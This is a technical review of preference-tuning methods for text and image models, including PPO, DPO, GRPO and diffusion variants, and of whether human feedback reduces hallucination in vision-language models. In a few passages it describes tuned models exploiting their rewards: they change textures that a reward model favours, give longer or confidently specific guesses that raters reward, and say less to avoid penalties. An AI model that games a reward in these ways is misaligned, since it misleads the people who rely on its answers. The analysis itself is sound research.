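$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip holds a number between the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the opening word of "no one" had probability 0.10, a good score gives the model a reason to raise that to 0.12 and no reason to go further in this round. A rise to 0.45 would take about nine rounds. The limit exists because the scores describe answers from the model as it was, and they become a poor guide once the model has changed a lot. Clipping restrains each round relative to the one before, whereas the KL penalty restrains the whole of training relative to the reference model.

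This training takes a lot of memory and computation because the developer has to keep the tuned model, the reference model, the reward model and the value function in memory, and has to generate new answers throughout. Its advantage is that it is on-policy, meaning that the reward model scores the tuned model's current answers, including the mistaken ones.

### Learning directly from pairs: DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the tuned model:

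$$r(c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The sum $Z(c)$ runs over all possible outputs, so nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and there $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the model itself, with $y_w$ for the output that people preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected:

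$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the reward model's loss from the previous section, but replaces each answer's score with the change in its log-probability. The developer needs no separate reward model and generates no answers during training.

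The two routes give the same result in the motorcycle example. Tuning at $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of "no one" from 0.10 to 0.45 and lowered that of "a woman" from 0.60 to 0.37. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.51 and −0.49, and their difference is 2, which equals the reward gap. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88 percent of raters preferring "no one" to "a woman". If they did, the probabilities in the table's second column would minimise the DPO loss. If every rater chose "no one", the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and would stop only when training ended.

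Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raised one and lowered the other without this weight, and on a summarising task the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. In *IRIS*, a paper on hallucination in image-to-text models, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn that this gap can widen while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Suppose every training pair prefers "no one" to "a woman", and training moves the model's probabilities to 0.08 for "no one", 0.20 for "a woman" and 0.72 for "a man". The loss goes down because the probability of "a woman" has fallen far more than that of "no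 one", but the model now favors another invented rider, one the raters never saw. *IRIS* adds a term to the loss that discourages the preferred answer from becoming less probable relative to the reference model.

The source of the pairs also matters. Standard DPO trains on a fixed collection, and Rafailov and colleagues assume that its answers came from the reference model. When they didn't, they advise first training the model to imitate the preferred answers. *IRIS* goes further, claiming that answers written by people or other models teach almost nothing because the reference model assigns them such low probability that the weight on those pairs vanishes. The loss contradicts this at the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero and every pair has the same weight, however improbable its answers. A sounder objection is that pairs of answers from other sources may never include the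 mistakes the model actually makes. *IRIS* has the model generate its own candidates in every round, which addresses the problem under either explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that developers used DPO for Qwen2.5-VL. They write that DPO costs less and trains more steadily than reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning is more flexible because its reward can be a rule or a combination of scores, while DPO needs paired or ranked responses.

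### Scoring in groups: GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the trials of PPO but drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value function's estimate. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

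with $G$ for the size of the group and std for the standard deviation. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio. In the version set out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the KL penalty is a separate term of the objective and no longer a deduction from the reward.

Suppose the model answers the motorcycle question eight times. One answer, "no one", gets a reward of 2, and the other seven get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the advantage is 2.65 for "no one" and −0.38 for each other answer. A reward of 0.02 for "no one" would have given the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So when a group contains only two reward values, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages, although it matters a lot in the exact solution.

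*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This limits reweighting in practice, because a group can miss an unlikely answer. A group of eight misses "no one" 43 percent of the time when its probability is 0.10, and 92 percent of the time when it is 0.01. At 0.01, even a group of 64 misses it more than half the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of these methods, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use for PPO.

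### Tuning text-to-image models

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same objective and the same solution for pictures. However, the probability that a language model produces a particular text can be computed directly, while a diffusion model can arrive at one picture through countless sequences of noisy intermediate pictures, whose probabilities can't all be added up. The methods below work around this problem in different ways.

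The oldest of them stays closest to ordinary training. Lee, Liu and colleagues used it in 2023 for the Stable Diffusion experiment described earlier. The developer generates pictures, scores them, and trains on them with the usual noise-prediction loss, but multiplies the loss for each picture by a weight that depends on its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(x_0, c)\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_s, s, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

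Here $x_0$ is the finished picture. If the pictures come from the reference model and the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, the weighted collection is distributed exactly like the solution $\pi^*$, so a network that learned it perfectly would match $\pi^*$. But when $\beta$ is small, a few pictures dominate the training. The weights also cannot be negative, so a picture with three tigers instead of four contributes little or nothing, and the model never learns to move away from it.

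#### Denoising as a series of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the production of a picture as a series of decisions, much as PPO treats a text. At each step the network predicts a slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler draws the next one at random from a bell curve around that prediction. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate, even though the probability of the finished picture is not. The method, called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), makes the steps that led to a high-scoring picture more probable. Its gradient is

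$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) \sum_s \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{s-1} \mid x_s, c)\right]$$

with $p_\theta(x_{s-1} \mid x_s, c)$ for the probability of moving from the picture at noise level $s$ to the one at the next level down. In its simplest form, DDPO can use each batch of pictures for only one update. A second form corrects for the difference between the current model and the one that made the pictures, so that a batch lasts for several updates. As *HERO* (2024) describes, it borrows PPO's clipping to keep those updates small.

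The model receives the reward only after the last step, and every step shares it equally. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the early steps less weight, reasoning that later randomness leaves them little influence on the result. If the early steps set the coarse layout, including the number of tigers, this weighting may work better for sharpness and finish than for counting.

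DDPO's basic objective has no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), so its exact solution is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, and only clipping and early stopping limit how far the model moves. *DPOK* (2023) adds the penalty. Ideally it would apply to the finished picture, but that picture's probability is impractical to compute, so DPOK penalises the divergence at every denoising step. The sum of these divergences is never smaller than the divergence for the finished picture, so the penalty is, if anything, too strict. *DLPO* (2024), which adapts these methods to synthetic speech, compares DPOK's form of the penalty with one that subtracts it from the reward. Its own method includes the diffusion model's training loss in the reward instead.

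#### Gradients through the reward model

DDPO and DPOK use the reward only as a number. But a reward model such as PickScore is a neural network, so a developer can also calculate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, send this gradient back through the finished picture into the denoising steps that produced it, and adjust the denoising network to raise the score. This gives them information about thousands of pixels from each picture, instead of the single number that DDPO gets.

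Training a model directly on the reward's gradient requires a reward with a usable gradient. A rule that counts tigers and returns right or wrong has none, and neither does a person's click. Following the gradient is also risky, because the quickest way to raise the score may be to change a texture or colour to which the reward model happens to be sensitive. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call these gradients sharp and brittle for that reason in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. DPOK avoids sending gradients through the whole chain of steps because doing so takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

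Kang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method takes one denoising step from a half-finished picture, estimates what the finished picture would look like, and sends the gradient of the score back through only the estimate and that step. A KL penalty at every step keeps the network near the reference model.

#### Pairs and groups for pictures

Diffusion-DPO carries DPO over to pictures. Since it cannot compare the probabilities of two finished pictures, it compares how well the network removes noise from them. The developer adds noise to the preferred and the rejected picture, and both the network in training and the reference network predict it. Let $d_w$ be the squared error of the network in training minus that of the reference network on the preferred picture, and $d_l$ the same for the rejected one. The loss, which Li, Xu and colleagues derive step by step, comes down to

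$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta' (d_w - d_l)\right)$$

where $\beta'$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the network gets better at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. It has the weakness of DPO for text, since a network that gets worse at both pictures still lowers its loss if it gets much worse at the rejected one.

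Li, Xu and colleagues criticise Diffusion-DPO on other grounds. When a network cannot match $\pi^*$ exactly, the direction of the KL divergence determines what kind of error it makes. On their analysis, Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the divergence from the target to the model, which penalises the model for leaving out anything people like and tends to produce diluted compromises. They reverse the direction so that the model concentrates on what people like most. Lee, Kim and colleagues instead blame the reversed direction, which reinforcement learning also uses, for the loss of variety in tuned models, and they train with the first one. The two groups largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether diluted compromises or lost variety is the worse fault. For faithfulness to a prompt, it matters a good deal whether the compromise affects the style of the tigers or their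 number.

Flow-GRPO (2025) applies GRPO to flow models, a newer kind of generator that follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. Because a fixed path leaves no decisions to reward, the method adds a controlled amount of randomness to each step during training. The model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and the algorithm compares their scores. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same framework of step-by-step decisions to describe DDPO and GRPO for diffusion models.

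GRPO divides the score differences within each group by the group's standard deviation, which removes their original scale. If all eight pictures in a group correctly show four tigers, but their scores differ by a few hundredths because of the lighting, this division makes those differences as large as the difference between a right and a wrong count in another group. Once a model gets most prompts right, a growing share of its training may therefore concern lighting, unless the reward gives exactly equal scores to equally correct pictures.

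### Choosing without tuning: best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the generator. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The experiment in the previous section in which GPT-4o picked the best of eight answers used this method.

If the reward model prefers "no one", the invented probabilities for the motorcycle give a $1 - 0.9^n$ chance that the user sees "no one" after $n$ draws. Six draws give 0.47, about the same as tuning at $\beta = 1$, and nineteen give 0.86, the same as tuning at $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward model prefers "a woman", the user sees that answer more than 99 percent of the time with six draws, so selection amplifies a mistaken reward as tuning does. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of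 2.

Best-of-n takes more computation at every use, because the model must generate $n$ answers to deliver one. Rafailov and colleagues found it a strong competitor on their text tasks, with gains that levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 draws. It is also a useful baseline for measuring what tuning adds, because every answer it delivers comes from the unchanged model. A tuned model that is right no more often than best-of-n may have learned only to give its better answers more reliably.

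Lee, Kim and colleagues alternate between selection and tuning. A search during generation finds varied pictures with high rewards, and the diffusion model then trains on those pictures so that later users get similar ones without the search.

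## Does tuning change what the model says about an image?

The same mathematics applies whether the reward favours the answer "a woman" or "no one", so only experiments can show which way human feedback moves a model's answers. The most informative experiments compare a model just before and just after feedback tuning and have people check its answers against the pictures, but few do both. The best-known ones date from 2023 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date. Some are still useful because they separate the effect of feedback from the effect of better training examples, which later work often doesn't.

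### Choosing the better of two answers

LLaVA-RLHF, the model that gave the long answer about the motorcycle's rider, was trained on about 10,000 comparisons between answers. Sun and colleagues generated the answers with the version of LLaVA already trained on better examples, and 28 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose between them. The workers were instructed to put honesty before helpfulness. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or $5,000 including trials. The most active worker gave 4,006 labels, roughly a quarter of the total.

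The reward model trained on these choices agreed with the labellers nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another, but in early trials it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in answers from the model being tuned. Sun and colleagues also found that tuned models tended to write more, and that longer answers contained more hallucinations.

Their main remedy, which they call factual augmentation, is to give the reward model written facts about the picture. For most questions these are five human-written captions of the picture, and for some they are three written explanations of the right answer. In one illustration, a sign advertises Javier's Tacos, a Mexican fast-food restaurant, and the model being tuned answers "American Fast Food". Even if the reward model can't read the sign, it can detect that the answer contradicts the captions, and it gives a reward of 0. The reward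 model receives these facts both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores new answers, but the model being tuned is never given them. Some of the human knowledge in this reward therefore comes from the caption writers rather than the raters.

Sun and colleagues also added two simple rules to the reward. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question received 2 extra points, and a length term changed the reward in proportion to the number of tokens. An extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by about 1.1 points on general questions and 4.5 points on requests for a detailed description, but raised it by about 0.3 points on questions that called for complex reasoning. The team then trained the model with PPO for about 500 steps on about 72,000 questions.

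### Which part of the training helped?

Sun and colleagues tested several versions of the smaller, seven-billion-parameter (7B) model on four benchmarks. MMHal-Bench is their 96-question hallucination test. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 without access to the picture, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written reference answer. GPT-4 also rates the answers on LLaVA-Bench, but relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, so scores can exceed 100. The other two benchmarks have known answers. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a particular object is in the picture, and MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

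| Version of the 7B model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 38.7 |
| Original LLaVA with ordinary feedback tuning | 1.4 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 40.0 |
| Better supervised data | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Better data, ordinary feedback tuning, 7B reward model | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Better data, ordinary feedback tuning, 13B reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
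| Better data, factual augmentation, 13B reward model | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Better supervised data raised all four scores. Adding ordinary feedback tuning raised only the LLaVA-Bench score, and a larger reward model raised it further without improving the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers, which earned higher rewards without containing fewer hallucinations. With factual augmentation, the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. But their method combines the captions with the two extra rules, so we can't tell from the table how much of this gain came from the captions alone.

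The size of each step is also uncertain. A more detailed table in the same work lists the original 7B model's MMHal-Bench score as 1.55, not 1.3. With a baseline of 1.55, better data added about 0.2 points and feedback tuning added about 0.3. With a baseline of 1.3, better data added 0.5 points.

The MMHal-Bench score can rise without a drop in hallucinations, because more informative answers also raise it. Sun and colleagues report the share of hallucinated answers separately, and feedback tuning did not reduce it. The share went from 67 to 68 percent for the 7B model and from 55 to 57 percent for the 13B model, a difference of one or two answers out of 96. The earlier fall in these shares came entirely from better supervised data.

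These shares come from GPT-4, which judged the answers using written notes on each picture because it couldn't see the pictures themselves. Sun and colleagues checked its verdicts on two models and found that it agreed with people 94 percent of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu, Yao and colleagues argue in *RLHF-V* that the notes are incomplete and that GPT-4 can't detect errors they don't cover. They had people label the 13B LLaVA-RLHF's answers to the same questions and found hallucinations in 65.6 percent of them, compared with GPT-4's 57 percent.

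Three evaluators who did not know which model had written which answer preferred the tuned model to the version before feedback tuning. For the 7B models, they chose the tuned answer 35 times and the earlier one 20 times, with 41 ties. For the 13B models, they chose the tuned answer 49 times and the earlier one 11 times, with 36 ties. This is the only direct human evaluation in the work, and it measures preference, not accuracy. Combined with the flat hallucination rates, it suggests that tuning made answers more helpful or more appealing. The evidence that tuning made them more accurate is much weaker.

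Results on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, suggest that feedback tuning also made the 7B model more reluctant to say "yes" without making it clearly better at telling what was there. The model answered "yes" to 41.8 percent of the questions after tuning, down from 47.1 percent, although "yes" is correct for half of them. On the part of the test where the absent objects are chosen at random, the published figures imply that the model confirmed about 74 percent of the objects that were present, down from about 81 percent, and wrongly confirmed about 5 percent of the absent ones, down from about 8 percent. Its accuracy on this part fell slightly, from 86.1 to 84.8 percent. Accuracy rose by about half a point on the two parts where the absent objects are more plausible.

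After feedback tuning, the MMBench score fell from 52.1 to 51.4 for the 7B model but rose from 57.5 to 60.1 for the 13B model. Sun and colleagues compare the small loss to the "alignment tax" in text models, where feedback tuning can reduce a smaller model's general ability. They expect larger models to avoid this loss, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Marking the words that are wrong

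A person's choice between two long descriptions gives the model little information about which words were wrong. Two projects from 2023 instead had people mark the errors, and both also used people to evaluate the results.

Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP write four descriptions for each of 4,000 photographs, and ten annotators labelled the segments of all 16,000 texts as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. They then adapted DPO so that it could train on single segments without pairs. Let $r$ be the logarithm of a segment's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

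$$-\log \sigma(\beta r) \text{ for an accurate segment, and } -\log \sigma(-\beta r) \text{ for an inaccurate one.}$$

Training therefore makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable. The version that worked best ignored analysis.

People then labelled new descriptions of 50 other pictures in the same way. The share of inaccurate words, leaving out analysis, fell from 29 percent to 17 percent, the 41 percent reduction given in the abstract. When the reward model scored 64 descriptions from the untuned model, the best had 13 percent inaccurate words, a reduction of 55 percent, and the worst had 47 percent. InstructBLIP could already write much more accurate descriptions than it usually did, so a reward that only reweights existing outputs could improve accuracy a lot.

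The 41 percent figure applies when the model always writes its most probable next token. When the tuned model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, 25 percent of its words were inaccurate, only slightly below the 29 percent for the untuned model writing its most probable tokens. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that the tuned descriptions were slightly more generic, which may account for some of the reduction in errors.

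Penalising analysis along with inaccuracy removed the benefit. The share of inaccurate words was then 30 percent, or 42 percent with random picks. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of commentary. When training made that sentence less likely, the model may have kept describing the image after it had run out of accurate things to mention. Even correct labels from raters could have this effect, because it depends on what the model tends to write in place of a penalised sentence.

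The reward model also helped select descriptions from two models whose outputs it had not been trained on. Using it to pick the best of 16 descriptions cut the share of inaccurate words from 19.5 to 16.6 percent for LLaVA and from 52.4 to 29.3 percent for mPLUG-Owl, another open model. The abstract reports a 57 percent improvement for mPLUG-Owl, but these figures, which come from human evaluation, work out to 44 percent.

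Segment labels show the model what to avoid but don't give it the right answer, so Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the faulty segments. In one example, two descriptions of a clock tower give the time as 11:50 and 11:20, and the annotator corrected it to 15:26. Choosing between the two descriptions would not have taught the model to read the clock. The project collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and needed between two and three corrections each. The most common errors were missing or misidentified objects (41 percent), wrong positions (20 percent) and wrong numbers (17 percent).

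Each original answer and its corrected version form a pair for DPO. Yu and colleagues use a variant called dense DPO, which gives more weight to the corrected words. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\right]$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. In an answer of 80 tokens with 8 corrected, the corrected tokens would have 36 percent of the weight instead of 10 percent.

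Yu and colleagues started with Muffin, whose language part has 13 billion parameters. Before the feedback stage, they trained it on VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures with short answers from people. They also stopped cropping training images at random, since cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions. Human annotators then marked the errors in 146 responses, which included answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and 50 detailed descriptions. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of error.

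| Version | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Supervised training on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| With feedback, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| With feedback, dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The number of faulty answers fell from 109 to 95 after the supervised stage and to 81 after the feedback, so each stage accounts for half of the improvement. The abstract's claim of a 34.8 percent reduction in hallucination refers only to object errors. Answers with any error fell by 26 percent. Supervised training on VQAv2, which contains many counting questions, produced most of the reduction in number errors, but errors about objects and positions fell only after the feedback.

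This is better evidence than LLaVA-RLHF's that human feedback can make a model's statements more accurate, because people checked the answers and the table reports the supervised stage separately. Dense DPO matters much less, since it beat ordinary DPO by only three answers out of 146. In a corrected pair, the words before the first correction are identical and cancel out of the ordinary DPO loss, so training already focuses on the error and extra weighting can add little.

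The feedback seems to have helped most with long descriptions. On the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, the share of faulty answers fell from 68.8 percent to 58.3 percent with supervised training and then to 52.1 percent with feedback. If both sets of figures come from the same labels, the number of faulty descriptions among the other 50 fell from 43 to 39 and then to 31. LLaVA 1.5, a later version of LLaVA without feedback tuning, also had errors in 52.1 percent of its MMHal-Bench answers. A stronger starting model could therefore match the whole procedure on short questions, though LLaVA 1.5 did worse across all 146 answers, with errors in 61.0 percent.

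Yu and colleagues also argue that corrections are a more efficient form of feedback than choices. With 200 corrected answers, their model reached about the same hallucination rate as it did with 2,200 comparisons from the LLaVA-RLHF data. This probably overstates the advantage of corrections, because they address mistakes that Muffin itself had made, while LLaVA had written the answers in the other dataset. When Yu and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9 percent in relative terms, as one would expect if feedback works best on a model's own mistakes.

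Another test looked at objects that models mention because they usually belong in a scene, such as a person in a street. Across four kinds of scene, LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated the ten most common objects 9.2 percentage points more often in their usual setting than on average. For the tuned Muffin, the increase was 1.7 points. This fits the idea that feedback teaches a model to rely on the image before mentioning a likely object. However, the test didn't include Muffin before tuning, so it can't show that the feedback caused the difference.

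### Explanations and written criticism

Two other early methods, ILLUME and DRESS, often appear in surveys of this field but provide little evidence on the same question. Brack, Schramowski and colleagues introduced ILLUME in 2022 to improve the explanations a model gives for its answers about a picture. The model writes several explanations, a person picks the ones that fit, and the model trains on those before the next round. The training uses no reward model and resembles supervised fine-tuning on examples the model wrote itself. The person judges whether an explanation makes sense as a reason for the answer, which is different from checking every detail of a description.

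DRESS (2023) trains a model on written criticism of its answers, with suggestions for improving them. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (2024), it aims to make the answers helpful, honest and harmless. A large language model writes the criticism. GPT-3.5 Turbo also helped to create the 5,874 examples in DRESS's safety dataset, VLSafe, although people took part too. DRESS therefore shows what feedback can do when a model applies human criteria, but not what people's own judgements add.

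### A larger dataset and a stronger model

These early collections of human judgements were small. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 10,000 items for LLaVA-RLHF and 5,700 for RLHF-V, though RLHF-V's published experiments used only 1,400. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected more than 120,000 ranked pairs of answers to about 30,000 questions on images, videos and safety. More than 50 annotators and eight experts worked on them for two months, and questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

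Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered questions about images. Annotators scored each answer for faithfulness to the picture, helpfulness and ethics, and then ranked the answers overall. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one to avoid comparing two wrong answers, such as the two readings of the clock. They added deliberate errors to create a worse answer when all were equally good. Training uses the overall ranking, which still combines accuracy with helpfulness.

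The training method is DPO on all pairs with different ranks, with a $\beta$ that varies from pair to pair:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer, $\beta_0$ is the starting value, and $w$ and $k$ are settings the developer chooses. A large difference in scores can raise $\beta$ to at most $1 + w$ times its starting value. At the start of training, a pair's influence is proportional to its $\beta$, so pairs with an obvious winner count for more. These pairs may not teach the model the most about accuracy, since a small but important error in an otherwise good answer may produce only a small difference in scores.

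The reward model that sets these weights writes a critique before giving a score. On 170 pairs from the project's own data, it agreed with people 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, the test of hard cases described earlier, it was right only 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for GPT-4o. Its mistakes have limited effect here because people had already decided which answer in each pair was better, and the reward model affects only how much the pair counts.

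Zhang and colleagues tuned three small open models. The largest, LLaVA-OneVision with seven billion parameters, gave the following results.

| Test | Who or what judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, wins against another model (%) | GPT-4o | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed descriptions | GPT-4o | 91.8 | 104.0 |
| MMHal-Bench score | GPT-4o | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers (%) | GPT-4o | 38.5 | 38.5 |
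| Descriptions that mention an absent object (%) | object labels | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| POPE, most difficult part (%) | known answers | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| OCRBench, reading text in images (%) | known answers | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| RealWorldQA (%) | known answers | 66.4 | 65.8 |

The largest gains are on the conversation tests, which GPT-4o judges. Scores on tests that compare the model's statements with object labels or known answers mostly rose or fell by a point or two. Reading text in images appears to be an exception, but two other text-reading tests improved by only 0.1 and 0.5 points. On MMHal-Bench, as with LLaVA-RLHF, the score rose but the share of hallucinated answers did not change. That share did not clearly fall in the two smaller models either, going from 49.0 to 46.3 percent in one and staying at about 55 percent in the other.

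The tuned model's average rate of unsafe behaviour, by the project's measures, also fell from 40.2 to 13.9 percent. It refused more of the harmful requests, but its score for identifying risks fell from 82.0 to 76.0 percent. The two smaller models improved on that test.

People supplied the training judgements in this project, but the main results include no human evaluation of the tuned models. This is a serious gap because GPT-4o wrote some of the answers that the models learned from and also graded the conversations. If it gives higher grades to answers that resemble its own, the gains in conversation will look larger than they would to people.

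Another experiment in the same work suggests that both the human rankings and the source of the answers mattered. Zhang and colleagues had the 7B model write eight answers to each question, ranked them with reward models, and trained the 7B model on the resulting pairs. The gains were much smaller than with the human-ranked data. On some difficult multiple-choice questions all eight answers were wrong, and occasionally they were identical, so no ranking could have taught the model a correct one. The human-ranked data contained answers from much larger models, and sometimes corrections from the annotators, which the small model might never have produced. Training a copy of the model to imitate only the top-ranked answers would help show how much of the improvement came from those answers and how much from people's comparisons between answers.

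## Does the tuned model see and know more, or does it only answer differently?

The answers about the Houston airport photograph give a first idea of what feedback adds. Sun and colleagues list answers from three versions of LLaVA. The original model answered that the photo was taken at an airport. The version trained on better supervised data answered "the Houston airport", which already matches the reference answer. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental.

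So the model already named the city before feedback tuning, and the tuned model added a specific airport. George Bush Intercontinental is the larger of Houston's two main airports, so a model that knows only the city could always give that name and probably be right more often than not. A specific name looks more helpful than a city to a rater who does not know Houston, so the guess could earn a reward even if it was wrong.

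One could test this with photographs from both Houston airports, each showing a similar welcome sign. A model that recognises the terminals would name each airport correctly, while one that guesses would give the same name for both. One could also ask the earlier version of LLaVA many times which Houston airport the picture shows. If it often named George Bush Intercontinental, tuning only made it give, without being asked, a name it already associated with the city. That seems likely, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The project's 10,000 comparisons therefore carry at most 1.25 kilobytes, nearly all of it about other pictures.

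### Four explanations for fewer hallucinations

When a tuned model has a lower measured hallucination rate, it may be using the image better or expressing more readily knowledge it already had. It may also have become more cautious or changed its style. A change in style can lower the measured rate if the judge misses errors in differently worded answers. Each explanation predicts a different result in a suitable test.

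| Explanation | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| Better use of the image | Answers change correctly when one detail of the picture changes, and errors fall without a loss of coverage |
| Readier expression of existing knowledge | The untuned model already gives the right answer in some of many attempts, or its internal activations contain it |
| More caution | The model makes fewer claims, or answers "no" more often even when the picture supports "yes" |
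| Change of style | The improvement disappears when someone breaks both models' answers into single claims and checks each one |

Several of these can be true of one model, and most experiments test for only one or two.

### Does the model just say less?

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, measured caution directly. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods and had each version describe pictures. Let $H$ be the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture, and $C$ the coverage. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage:

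$$\frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

A model that correctly names only one object has perfect accuracy but a low score. The table shows the scores on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, using the team's own detailed object labels. It also shows how often each version correctly answered the yes-or-no questions in AMBER, a hallucination benchmark.

| Tuning method | Description score, COCO | Yes-or-no accuracy, AMBER (%) |
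|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| Credit for each phrase | 78.7 | 87.4 |

GRPO made the model say less. If its descriptions contained no errors, its score of 51.4 would imply coverage of about 35 percent, compared with 50.5 percent before tuning. On a separate test that breaks detailed descriptions into single facts, the number of facts per description fell from 41.6 to 31.7, while the share that were faithful to the picture rose. Judged by that share alone, GRPO would appear to have worked.

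The cause is probably that GRPO gives every word of a description the same advantage. Suppose the model correctly describes a motorcycle by the road and a tree behind it, but invents a rider. If the invented rider pulls the description's reward below its group's average, training also makes the correct phrases less probable. Short descriptions are the safest response to such a reward. In a further run, Long and colleagues penalised only the hallucination rate of whole descriptions. The rate fell to 4 percent, but coverage collapsed. When they rewarded the combined score for whole descriptions instead, coverage rose but the hallucination rate climbed to 17 percent.

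Their own method scores each phrase separately. A phrase that mentions any absent object gets −1, whatever else it contains. A phrase that mentions a real object for the first time gets +1, a phrase that only repeats real objects gets 0, and a phrase with no recognised object gets −0.1. The phrases in the motorcycle example would get +1, −1 and +1. PPO's clipped objective uses these rewards directly as the advantages, so the mistake about the rider does not lower the probability of the phrase about the tree.

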